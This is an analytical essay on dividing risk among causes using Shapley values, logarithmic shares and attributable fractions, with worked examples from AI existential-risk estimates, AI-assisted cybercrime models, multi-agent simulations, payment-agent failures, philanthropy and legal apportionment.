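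The choice of scale matters more for large changes than it does in Carlsmith's case. Suppose one factor in a risk doubles and another rises 10-fold, so the risk goes from 1 unit to 20. The first factor adds 1 unit if it rises first and 10 if it rises second, an average of 5.5. The second adds 9 or 18, an average of 13.5. The ordinary Shapley shares of the 19-unit increase are therefore 29% and 71%. On the logarithmic scale, the shares are ln 2/ln 20 and ln 10/ln 20, or 23% and 77%.

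The difference between the two shares grows with the larger factor. If that factor rises 1,000-fold instead, the 2-fold factor's logarithmic share falls to 9%, because the doubling is now one of many that make up the total increase. Its ordinary share is still 25% and can never fall below that, because a doubling that comes last adds half of the final risk, however large the other factor is.

Both scales are valid. Finding how many expected deaths each factor adds requires the ordinary scale, because deaths are added, not multiplied. The logarithmic scale compares ratios, which may matter more when estimates range from one in ten thousand to one in two, and some models of cyber risk use logarithms for similar reasons. But a logarithmic share of 23% doesn't mean the factor added 23% of the expected deaths.

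Epidemiologists have a version of this method for risks that don't multiply exactly. *A Multiplicative Approach to Partitioning the Risk of Disease* (Land and Gefeller, 1998) proposed breaking a risk into factors that are multiplied together instead of amounts that are added. In a multiplicative version of the Shapley value, each cause gets the geometric mean, over all orders, of the factor by which it multiplies the risk. This is the same as calculating the ordinary Shapley value of the logarithm of the risk and then exponentiating the result.

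In the lung cancer data that Luo and colleagues used, smoking multiplies the risk by 7.9 in people without asbestos exposure and by 6.7 in people with it, for a geometric mean of 7.3. For asbestos the two factors are 5.6 and 4.7, with a mean of 5.1. Multiplying the baseline risk of 0.12% by both means gives the 4.51% risk of people with both exposures. The order in which the exposures are added still matters a little, because their joint effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects. Taking logarithms removes the influence of order completely only when the risk is an exact product.

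The method also requires every combination to carry some risk, since zero has no logarithm. Diseases usually have a baseline rate, so this is seldom a problem for them, but the three-cause AI example has zero risk when there are no dangers and when there is only racing. Replacing those zeros with 0.1 points would give racing 8.6% of the logarithmic increase, while replacing them with 0.001 points would give it 4.6%, and nobody could say which replacement is right. For the same reason, the method fails when removing one of Carlsmith's premises makes it false, because the product is then zero.

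### Dividing a disagreement

Logarithms are most useful for explaining why two forecasters disagree. Suppose a second forecaster, invented for this example, accepts Carlsmith's numbers for four premises but gives 80% to premise 3 and 60% to premise 5. Her estimate is 15.4%, three times his. Replacing his probabilities with hers one at a time divides the gap of 10.3 points:

| Order of replacement | Points from premise 3 | Points from premise 5 |
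|---|---|---|
| Premise 3, then premise 5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Premise 5, then premise 3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.4 | 3.9 |

The Shapley shares are 62.5% for premise 3 and 37.5% for premise 5. On the logarithmic scale, premise 3 gets ln 2/ln 3, or 63%, and premise 5 gets 37%. Premise 3 gets the larger share under both methods, which is a reason to discuss alignment first.

This calculation avoids the problem of missing probabilities, because both forecasters have given a number for every premise and any mixture of the two lists can be multiplied. Premises on which they agree get a share of zero. Unlike a split of one sixth each, the result shows the forecasters which disagreement to discuss, but it doesn't show why they disagree. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may for the same reason doubt that people could correct a failure, so settling the disagreement about premise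 3 could also change her mind about premise 5.

A list of premises can also leave out the main source of a disagreement. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* describes how its author's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. The product of the eleven claims' probabilities rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, so most of the change came from the adjustment made afterwards. The author had previously cut the product more than tenfold, partly out of deference to superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and to insiders in industry and government. In the new estimate, the author defers only to the superforecasters, and less than before. If the adjustment counts as one more factor, it rose from 0.09 to 0.41 and accounts for 93% of the change on the logarithmic scale, with the eleven claims together accounting for the other 7%.

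### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from four ways humanity might escape destruction. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems did emerge, their goals might keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Each is a layer of safety, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four layers' probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

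The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, since a survival story is a way for a premise to be false. His appendix restates his argument positively, with a chance of about 95% that we avoid this kind of catastrophe. But Cappelen and colleagues put the burden of explanation on people who dismiss the risk. They want these people to say which layer they expect to hold, and they argue that such confidence is hard to justify. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success to keep the risk of destruction below 5%.

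The two approaches also err in opposite directions, since Carlsmith's estimate is too low if he overlooks a route to catastrophe, and the estimate of Cappelen and colleagues is too high if they overlook a way to survive. They acknowledge that one could add a layer for other survival stories. Their total isn't directly comparable with his because they consider a period of a few thousand years and include catastrophes in which terrorists misuse AI, while he stops at 2070 and counts only catastrophes caused by systems that seek power themselves.

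Thinking about survival suggests another way to divide Carlsmith's estimate, by asking which premise fails first. There is a 35% chance that the systems won't be possible. If they are possible, there is a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak, which adds 13 points, and so on:

| First premise to fail | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 35.0% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 13.0% |
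| 3. Alignment much harder | 31.2% |
| 4. Major damage | 7.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 8.1% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| None | 5.1% |

Unlike the logarithmic shares, these are probabilities of distinct futures, but they give more weight to earlier premises. Premises 3 and 5 both have a probability of 40%, yet premise 3 accounts for almost four times as much of the chance of survival, because in most futures a premise before premise 5 has already failed.

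Cappelen and colleagues meet the same problem when the layers overlap. For example, humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. They point out that the total is the same whether this counts as a technical or a cultural plateau, but the choice changes each layer's share. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, crediting the first one that works gives the technical plateau 53% of our chance of survival and oversight 7%. Dividing by logarithms gives each layer 25%.

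The paper also shows how far small disagreements can compound. Its "strong optimist" gives each layer a 90% chance of working, which makes the probability of destruction 0.01%. Its "pessimist" gives each layer 10%, which makes it 65.6%, or 6,561 times higher. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist rates our chance of survival 6,561 times higher, but the chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, a ratio of less than three. The two differ by a factor of nine on each layer's probability of failure, so each of the four layers accounts for a quarter of their disagreement on the logarithmic scale.

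Two of their other characters, the "alignment fan" and the "cultural plateau fan", put the chance of destruction at 21.6% and 47.9%. On the logarithmic scale, alignment accounts for 59% of the gap, oversight for 51% and the technical plateau for 7%. The cultural plateau accounts for −17% because the cultural plateau fan, though more pessimistic overall, has more faith in a ban.

None of these calculations allows for one layer weakening another, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a real possibility. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In that case, better oversight would have made a ban less likely. Their chain of probabilities can't represent this, because it fixes the chance of a ban before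 accounting for oversight.

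## Attributions of AI risk computed so far

No published work found so far uses sequential fractions or the Shapley value to divide the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI among its causes. Researchers have applied these rules to smaller quantities, such as the yearly damage from cybercrime, the volatility of a simulated market and the money a payment program loses.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is the closest thing to an attribution of catastrophe risk. It estimated a separate probability of catastrophe for each of 24 risks. Even if companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards, all 24 estimates were above 5%, and five were above 10%. They add up to more than 145%, so they can't be shares of one probability. They could still be consistent, since the same catastrophe could count under several risks. The experts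 also assigned responsibility for dealing with the risks, mostly to AI developers and to governments and other regulators, but this doesn't measure how much of the risk each creates.

### Cybercrime with and without AI

The most developed calculation comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected damage per year is a product of four factors:

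number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

They estimated the factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, for attackers with the best current AI, and for attackers with an AI that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. "Current" means October 2025, when the best results they used were 55% of the tasks on one benchmark and 12.5% on the other, so the estimates for current AI don't cover later systems.

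Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join a panel. The panel estimated only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. This alone required 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons, and a second round after a group discussion. For the other eight models, a language model produced estimates in the role of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

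On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Three of the four factors in the attribution are quantities, which the simulated experts estimate least reliably.

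Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues divide the logarithm of the change in damage among them. No factor contributes the most in all nine models, and one that dominates one model can be negligible or even negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest factor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of police detection and attackers' limited infrastructure. With October 2025 AI, total damage rises in seven models and falls in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

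These shares divide the change in damage due to AI, not the total damage. A factor that AI doesn't change gets a share of zero, even though no attack could do damage without it. If the factors were compared with zero instead of their values without AI, each of the four would get 25% of the total damage, as with Carlsmith's premises.

The shares can also add up to a different change in total damage than the one the report gives. The attribution averages the experts' estimates of each of the four factors and then multiplies those averages, while the report's total is calculated from one expert's estimates at a time and then averaged. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave both the number of attackers and the damage per attack unchanged, and another thinks it will triple both. Each factor doubles on average, so the attribution divides up a fourfold rise. But the experts' totals are 1 and 9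 times the baseline, which average to a fivefold rise.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and they don't model in detail how defenders would respond. The largest increase with October 2025 AI is in phishing, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

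### Rises and falls in the same 100%

To make the models comparable, Murray and colleagues divide each factor's logarithm by the sum of the absolute values of all four. An invented case shows the effect. Suppose AI quadruples the number of attackers, halves their probability of success and doubles the damage per attack:

| Factor | Multiplied by | Logarithm | Share of the net change | Share using absolute values |
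|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 4 | 1.39 | 100% | 50% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Probability of success | 0.5 | −0.69 | −50% | −25% |
| Damage per attack | 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 25% |
| Total | 4 | 1.39 | 100% | 50% |

The extra attackers alone would quadruple the damage, but their share is only 50%. The shares add up to 100% only if we ignore the minus sign. Each share is a proportion of all the movement in the factors, up or down. When any factor falls, this is not the same as a proportion of the increase in damage.

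The choice makes sense because the net change can be close to zero. If one factor doubles and another falls to 0.51 of its old value, damage rises by only 2%, and the first factor's share of the net change is 3,500%. Using absolute values keeps every share between −100% and 100%.

But the shares also remove any information about the size of the change in risk. If AI increased the number of attackers by 1% and changed nothing else, that factor would get 100%, the same as if the number had grown a hundredfold. In the espionage model, all four factors fall with October 2025 AI, so the shares add up to −100% and the factor that fell the most gets the largest negative share. Reporting the multipliers in the second column would avoid these problems. When a risk is a pure product of its factors, the shares can be calculated from the multipliers, and multiplying the multipliers together gives the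 total change.

### Negative shares from narrow ranges

Some of the negative shares may have little to do with AI. Murray and colleagues give two explanations, which apply together. The first is that the simulated experts sometimes expected AI tools to mislead attackers or slow them down, which would be a real effect. The second is that they stated their uncertainty differently from the baseline. Many baseline ranges included a small chance of a very high value, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges for the world with AI, which lowered the average.

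For quantities, the report uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 20, with a range from 10 to 150, which gives a mean of 40. If a simulated expert thinks that AI will raise the most likely number to 24, with a range from 16 to 32, the new mean is 24. The most likely number has risen by 20% but the mean has fallen by 40%, so the number of attackers gets a negative share even though the expert expects AI to increase it.

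Murray and colleagues mention negative shares in the models of data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks and espionage. The published shares don't show which of the two explanations applies. Repeating the attribution with the most likely values instead of the means would be a simple way to find out how many of the negative shares are real.

### Tracing a simulated crash to single actions

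Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the turbulence in a single run of a simulation among everything that the simulated people did. Language models play these people, or agents, in three environments:

| Environment | Agents | What they decide | What counts as risk | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | Whether to work and how much to consume | Unpredictable inflation | Work and consume at a rate of 80% |
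| Financial market | 10 | Whether to buy, sell or hold ten stock indices | Unpredictable returns | Hold |
| Social network | 20 | Whether to post, and whether to like or dislike posts | Polarised opinions | Do nothing |

An extreme event occurs when the risk measure crosses a threshold set by experts. The causes are all the agents' actions, between 270 and 410 in an average run. Removing an action means replacing it with the safe one and simulating the run again. The shares add up to the difference between the actual risk and the risk if every agent had always taken the safe action.

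Tang and colleagues average over 1,000 random orders. In runs with only 20 actions, where they could calculate the exact values, the estimates had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with them (1 would mean identical proportions). They also tested whether the highest-scoring actions mattered by replacing the top three or top ten with safe ones and comparing the fall in risk with that from four other ways of choosing actions. Across five language models and three environments, the Shapley scores produced the largest fall in 24 of the 30 comparisons. However, in the financial market, the top-three results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are identical to two decimal places under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

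The effect varies widely. In the economy, replacing the top three actions lowered the risk by 46% with Claude 3 Haiku but raised it by 32% with Qwen-Plus. The other methods did worse with Qwen-Plus, raising the risk by 55% to 86%. The risk can rise because a Shapley score averages over many hypothetical runs in which other actions are already safe, while the test changes three actions in the actual run.

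In both the attribution and the test, the remaining agents repeat their original actions even if prices or opinions have changed. If one agent's sale led others to sell, the calculation would keep their sales even when it removed the first one, and would give the first sale no share of the harm from the later ones. It leaves out reactions between agents, which are a large part of what people fear from many AI systems acting together.

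Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, based on a Gini index of the agents' contributions that averages between 0.33 and 0.61 depending on the environment and the language model. These values are not very high, since the index would be 0.5 if five of ten agents contributed equally and the other five contributed nothing. In the social network, the index is below 0.4, which would be consistent with 12 or more of the 20 agents contributing equally and the rest contributing nothing. The index also uses absolute values, so an agent that did much to calm the market counts toward the concentration of risk.

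The timing results are clearer. In the economy, the actions responsible for most of the risk came long before the event, typically in the first half of the run. In the other two environments, they mostly came just before it.

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), applies a related method, the Aumann–Shapley value, to real data on 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. The method raises every user's activity together in tiny steps and adds up the effects, as in the example of the rectangle whose two sides grow together. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of a measure of public attention. In samples of 100 people from the most visible 5% of users, the same tier's share was 48%. This is partly because such samples contain more popular users. A list of AI dangers could be biased in the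 same way if it contained only the most discussed ones. In the paper, calling a user a driver of events means only that the user has a large share, not that the events would have been different without that user.

### Which step made an AI agent fail?

When an AI agent fails at a multi-step task, for example by paying an improper refund, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah 2026) divides the probability of the failure among the steps. It removes a step by letting the agent choose again at that point, so the reference state is the agent's usual behaviour rather than a safe action.

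Shah checked the method on an artificial case in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total to divide is 0.91, which implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. Choosing again at one of them while the other stays wrong would therefore lower the probability of failure by 0.70, and the two separate effects add up to 1.40, more than the total. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 each. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for an irrelevant third step.

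Because the reference state is the same agent choosing again, the method finds steps at which the agent happened to choose badly but can't detect a constant tendency to choose badly, which is closer to what people mean by misalignment. If both steps always went wrong, choosing again would change nothing, and the method would have no risk to divide. Shah's program can also replace the model from a given step onward, which would reveal the tendency if the new model didn't share it.

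Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, asks whether simulated payment programs lose money because of their own decisions or because messages about payments arrive late or not at all. The programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so Sharma can replay each case exactly. Sharma first repairs all the messages and attributes the fall in losses to infrastructure, then replaces the program with the best available one and attributes the further fall to the original program's policy. The remaining losses are those that even the best program would incur.

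Sharma uses a sequential decomposition in one fixed order to determine whether the agent or the system was at fault, and concludes that the question has an exact answer. But the published figures are enough to calculate the decomposition in the other order too. One program loses an average of $134.15, while the best program loses an average of $31.37 with or without repairs.

| Order | Infrastructure | Program's policy | Remaining loss |
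|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the messages, then replace the program | 59.3% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Replace the program, then repair the messages | 0% | 76.6% | 23.4% |

The 59.3% is an interaction surplus, because this loss occurs only when a faulty message reaches a program that can't handle it. Averaging the two orders would attribute about 30% to infrastructure and about 47% to the policy.

Sharma uses the word "share" more carefully than Murray and colleagues and does not apply it to amounts that can be negative. For one reckless program, the infrastructure effect was −6.8% of the loss, because missing messages sometimes stopped the program from making a mistake. Sharma uses the Shapley value only to divide the infrastructure effect among individual messages. In one case, it assigned $14 of a $28 loss to each of two faults, although repairing either one would have prevented the whole loss.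 Finding the smallest set of repairs that removed a loss took 2.3 replays on average, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley calculation. Both methods identified repairs that removed the whole loss.

The study also measures the effect of leaving a cause off the list. In test cases where Sharma had planted the faults, a method that considered only the program's decisions attributed to those decisions $114,383 of losses that the infrastructure had caused.

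### Data, hardware and models

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) presents a framework for dividing the risk of a whole AI system while people are using it. The system's expected harm is approximately the sum of three parts, for its data, hardware and models. Each part has a risk budget, and a monitoring program changes the component whose estimated risk is too high, for example by disabling an unreliable source of information.

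Banerjee and Raju call the division operational. They don't claim that the three components are causally independent, or that a system's behaviour is enough to determine how much each contributes. The user's calibration of the ratings determines which component any interaction is assigned to, whereas the Shapley value has a stated rule for dividing interactions.

Banerjee and Raju's worked example uses invented numbers for an assistant that gives a clinician a confident answer, without sources, about combining two medicines. The ratings are 0.977 for data, 0.011 for hardware and 0.036 for models. Each rating is the probability that a component's hidden risk level is above zero, so 0.977 is the monitor's probability of a problem with the data, not the share of the harm the data would cause. The ratings therefore need not add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.024. Banerjee and Raju have not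 yet tested the framework on a real system.

Even with real data, the method could tell the components apart only if their faults affected behaviour differently. A careless model that trusts a poor source could give the clinician the same answer as a sound model misled by that source.

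## Shares of risk and the effects of feasible action

People mostly want shares of a risk to decide where to put effort. In the three-cause AI example, misalignment has a Shapley share of 10 of the 20 points, while malicious use and racing have 5 each, so work on misalignment seems likely to do the most good. That conclusion assumes that somebody can remove misalignment, that removing it leaves the other causes unchanged, that every cause takes the same effort to remove, and that nobody is reducing the others in the meantime.

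Even if all four held, a decision would need the marginal effect of an action, not the Shapley share of a cause. The marginal effect is the change in total risk that a particular feasible action would cause, given everything else as it is. Racing and malicious use have equal Shapley shares, but removing racing from the present world would prevent 12 points of risk, while removing malicious use would prevent only 10.

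### From attributable fractions to preventable risk

The attributable fraction comes closer, because it starts from the present world. But it measures preventable risk only under Benichou's three conditions, which are hard enough to meet that some epidemiologists define the fraction more weakly, as the proportion of disease linked to an exposure.

The condition that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged could fail for AI in a helpful way, since slowing the race might also give developers time to make their systems safer. The estimate must also be unbiased, which seems hard to show when there has been no catastrophe to check it against.

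The attributable fraction also describes complete removal, which is seldom possible. For partial reductions, epidemiologists use the generalised impact fraction:

generalised impact fraction = [Pr(D) − Pr*(D)] / Pr(D),

where Pr(D) is the probability of disease now and Pr*(D) is the probability after some specified change in people's exposure. The attributable fraction is the special case in which the change puts everyone at the lowest-risk level.

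In the French data on oesophageal cancer, the attributable fraction is 70.9% for drinking and 32.4% for smoking, but a campaign against smoking could still prevent more cases if smoking risk were easier to reduce. Suppose one campaign could bring half of the heavier smokers, chosen at random, down to the risk of lighter smokers, while another could do the same for only a tenth of the heavier drinkers. The smoking campaign would prevent about 16% of cases and the drinking campaign about 7%.

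### Halving one cause or trimming another

To do the same calculation for AI, let m, u and r be the probabilities that misalignment, malicious use and racing are present, and suppose that they are independent of one another. The total risk in points is then

4m + 2u + 2mu + 6mr + 6mur.

The coefficients are the interaction surpluses from the original example. At present all three probabilities are 1 and the risk is 20 points. Halving the probability of racing prevents 6 of those points, an impact fraction of 30%. Cutting the probability of misalignment by a tenth prevents 1.8 points, or 9%. Misalignment has twice racing's Shapley share, but the feasible action against racing prevents more than three times as much risk.

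The formula also helps to explain what the Shapley value measures. Suppose the other two causes each have the same probability, t, of being present. Removing a given cause then prevents the following number of points:

| Probability that each other cause is present, t | Misalignment | Malicious use | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 (the present world) | 18 | 10 | 12 |
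| Average over all values of t from 0 to 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The last row is the Shapley value. It gives equal weight to every level of danger between a world with no other causes and the present world, although any action has to start from today's level.

If racing had already ended, removing misalignment would prevent only 6 points instead of 18, and cutting it by a tenth would prevent 0.6. A funder could not tell this from a 50% share on a chart. An action's effects on other causes also matter. If halving racing also made misalignment 10% less likely, the action would prevent 7.2 points instead of 6.

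Another advantage of small reductions is that their effects nearly add up. Cutting each cause by a tenth separately would prevent 1.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points, a total of 4.0, while cutting all three together would prevent 3.7. For complete removal, the separate effects add up to 40 points, but the joint effect is only 20. Because modest measures overlap very little, comparing them avoids much of the difficulty that the Shapley value is meant to solve.

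### What a billion dollars buys

Costs can reverse the ranking entirely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a billion dollars would cut misalignment by a tenth, malicious use by 30% or racing by half:

| Cause | Shapley share | Points prevented by complete removal | Reduction for $1 billion | Points prevented for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10 | 18 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
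| Racing | 5 | 12 | 50% | 6.0 |

The cause with the largest share is now the one where an extra billion would prevent the least risk. But the money shouldn't necessarily all go to racing, because each grant changes how much the next one can achieve. Suppose each further billion spent on a cause cuts what remains of it by the same percentage as the one before. The second billion would still prevent the most if spent on racing, another 3 points. The third would then prevent 1.7 points if spent on malicious use, 1.5 on racing and 0.9 on misalignment.

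If four billion dollars is to be spent in whole billions, the best plan gives three to racing and one to malicious use, and prevents 11.9 points. Spending everything on misalignment, which has the largest share, would prevent 6.2. Dividing the money in proportion to the shares, with two billion for misalignment and one each for racing and malicious use, would prevent 10.1. The proportional plan does fairly well considering that it ignores costs, but this result depends on the particular numbers.

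The philosopher Toby Ord recommends something like the proportional plan in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risks. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes his "Principle of Proportionality", under which the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to how much each contributes to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The critique objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, although he admits it is a key parameter.

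Equal tractability can justify the principle if returns diminish in such a way that each doubling of spending on a risk prevents the same fraction of it. A further dollar then prevents an amount proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending on it. The best allocation makes that ratio the same for every risk, so spending is proportional to size. For causes that interact, though, the right measure of size is how much risk removing the cause would prevent. In the AI example, this measure would give misalignment 45% of the money, racing 30% and malicious use 25%, whereas the Shapley shares would give them 50%, 25% and 25%.

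### Risks that don't need one another

Existential risks such as asteroids and engineered pandemics interact differently from the causes in the AI example, because each could destroy humanity without the others. If two independent risks have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one strikes is 28%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by 8 percentage points, but it would lower it by 10 if the larger risk had already been removed. Progress on one such risk makes work on the others more valuable, because averting one catastrophe helps only if no other strikes, whereas in the AI example progress on racing makes work on misalignment less valuable. A funder therefore needs to know which kind of interaction applies to decide how to respond to other people's progress.

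*A critique of The Precipice* approximates the value of eliminating one risk relative to another as the ratio of their probabilities. With a risk of 1 in 6 from AI and 1 in 100,000 from asteroids, that makes eliminating the AI risk about 17,000 times as valuable. If the risks are independent, the exact figure is the ratio of their odds, p/(1 − p), and comes to 20,000 in this case. Larger risks deserve more weight than their probabilities suggest, because leaving a large risk in place reduces the benefit of removing a small one. Ord notes in an appendix that this effect matters little when all the risks are close to zero.

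*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks when each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a constant amount. The chance of surviving all the risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the first dollar should go to the risk whose survival probability it raises by the largest proportion. In one of the paper's examples, raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% does more good than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is larger than 4% × 80%.

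The best plan can also spend nothing on some risks. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 80% and 95%, and the whole budget would add 4 percentage points to either. The best plan spends all of it on the first risk. The Shapley shares of the total risk are 81% and 19%, so a proportional plan would spend almost a fifth of the budget on the second. The loss would be small, since overall survival would rise from 76.0% to 79.7% instead of 79.8%.

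In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 to about 1.1, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce more effectively, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The chances of survival in these tasks could be as low as 1%, and the mistake would do less harm if every risk were below 10%.

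### Credit for doing good

The strongest advocacy for using Shapley values in decisions comes from philanthropy. Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that donors should stop judging themselves by counterfactual impact, the difference between the world with their contribution and the world without it.

His opening example has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need one donation each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can claim that all 15 units depended on them. If they fund Q and R, each can claim only 10, although the total is 20. Donors who maximise counterfactual impact could therefore both choose P. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each with P and 10 each with Q and R, so maximising Shapley value favours Q and R, the better outcome.

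Counterfactual impact is also too small for any redundant cause. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual difference, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. In Sempere's example, ten people release copies of the language model GPT-2, and the first release does all the harm. Each person's Shapley value is a tenth of that harm.

Dividing credit by Shapley value also removes a reason to delay contributing. If Alice waits until Bob has paid for his half of P and then claims all 15 units, her Shapley value is still 7.5.

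Sempere's argument is convincing as an account of credit but less so as a guide to decisions. Ord pointed out in a reply to the post that the advice goes wrong once Bob has paid. Alice can then produce 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q, but if she compares her Shapley value of 7.5 for P with 10 for Q, she will fund Q and leave Bob's money idle. Similarly, suppose a donor can give $5,000 either to a programme that would save three lives but is almost certain to get the money from someone else, or to one that would save a single life and has no other donor. The donor's Shapley value is about 1.5 lives for the first gift and 1 for the second, even though the first gift would change almost nothing.

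Ord's remedy is to apply the Shapley value only among people whose decisions are still "live" and to treat everyone else's decisions as part of the circumstances. If Alice is the only one still deciding, her Shapley value for completing P is 15, which is the marginal effect of completing it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had criticised reasoning from shares decades earlier with a case of 100 trapped miners, who can be lifted out by four people standing on a platform. Three people are on their way. You could join them or save ten other people elsewhere, in which case someone else would take your place on the platform. An equal share of the credit for the rescue is 25 lives, which looks better than ten, but if you go elsewhere, 110 people survive instead of 100.

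The Shapley value gives the right answer here if the calculation includes what you could achieve elsewhere. Your value is then 26 lives if you join and 28 if you leave. The difference of 2 is the marginal effect of leaving, 10 extra lives saved, divided by five. This is because your choice affects only what all five people achieve together, and the Shapley value divides any such change equally among them.

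### Three teams and one vaccine

*Cooperative or competitive altruism* defends Shapley values in cases where several organisations decide at about the same time. In one example, three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine, and one success is enough. Each team has a 12.5% chance of making the difference, because it must succeed while the other two fail. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. The post concludes that funders who count only counterfactual value would underinvest.

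In the discussion below the post, a critic proposed a version with costs. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2:

| Teams funded | Chance of a vaccine | Value added by the last team | Shapley share of each team | Total value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |

The best choice is to fund one or two teams. But with three teams, each one's share is 2.3 units, more than its cost of 2, so a rule of funding every team whose share covers its cost would fund all three. The third team adds only 1 unit, so it should do something else. Deciding by marginal effects gives the right answer if the teams decide in turn or talk to one another. If they decide separately, and each assumes the other two will go ahead, all three may drop out, which is what the post's author worries about.

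The author replies that large funders are seldom the last to decide, because they return every year and others adjust to what they do. This is a fair objection to careless estimates of marginal effects. If a government cuts its own spending when a charity steps in, the charity's effect is smaller than its grant suggests. But the remedy is to estimate how the government would react and count that reaction as a consequence of the grant. A Shapley value doesn't account for the reaction unless someone includes it in the calculation.

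Splitting a participant changes the shares, just as splitting a cause does. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the analyst lists the state as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations and the cost rises to $2.20 each. Someone deciding whether to pay for the reminders needs the marginal cost, which is $0.20 per additional vaccination under either list.

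### Dividing the bill after an accident

Shares are more useful when the harm has already happened and somebody has to pay for it. Victims can often claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide the cost among themselves. No available action can change the size of the harm, and the payments have to add up to it.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, analyse cases in which one person causes an injury and others make it worse. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing $60,000 of damage, and a surgeon's mistake then adds $40,000. The driver alone would have caused $60,000, and the surgeon would have caused nothing without the first accident. The Shapley value charges the driver $80,000 and the surgeon $20,000, because they split the added damage equally. With three people who cause damages d₁, d₂ and d₃ in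 succession, the payments are

first: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
second: d₂/2 + d₃/3
third: d₃/3.

Nobody pays for damage that occurred before their own involvement.

Ferey and Dehez also set limits on what a court may reasonably order. Each wrongdoer should pay at least the damage they would have caused alone, and at most the damage their participation added. The same limits apply to groups of wrongdoers. In the example, the driver should pay between $60,000 and $100,000, and the surgeon between $0 and $40,000. In the AI example, the limits for each cause are its lowest and highest shares across all orders of removal. For misalignment, these are 4 and 18 points.

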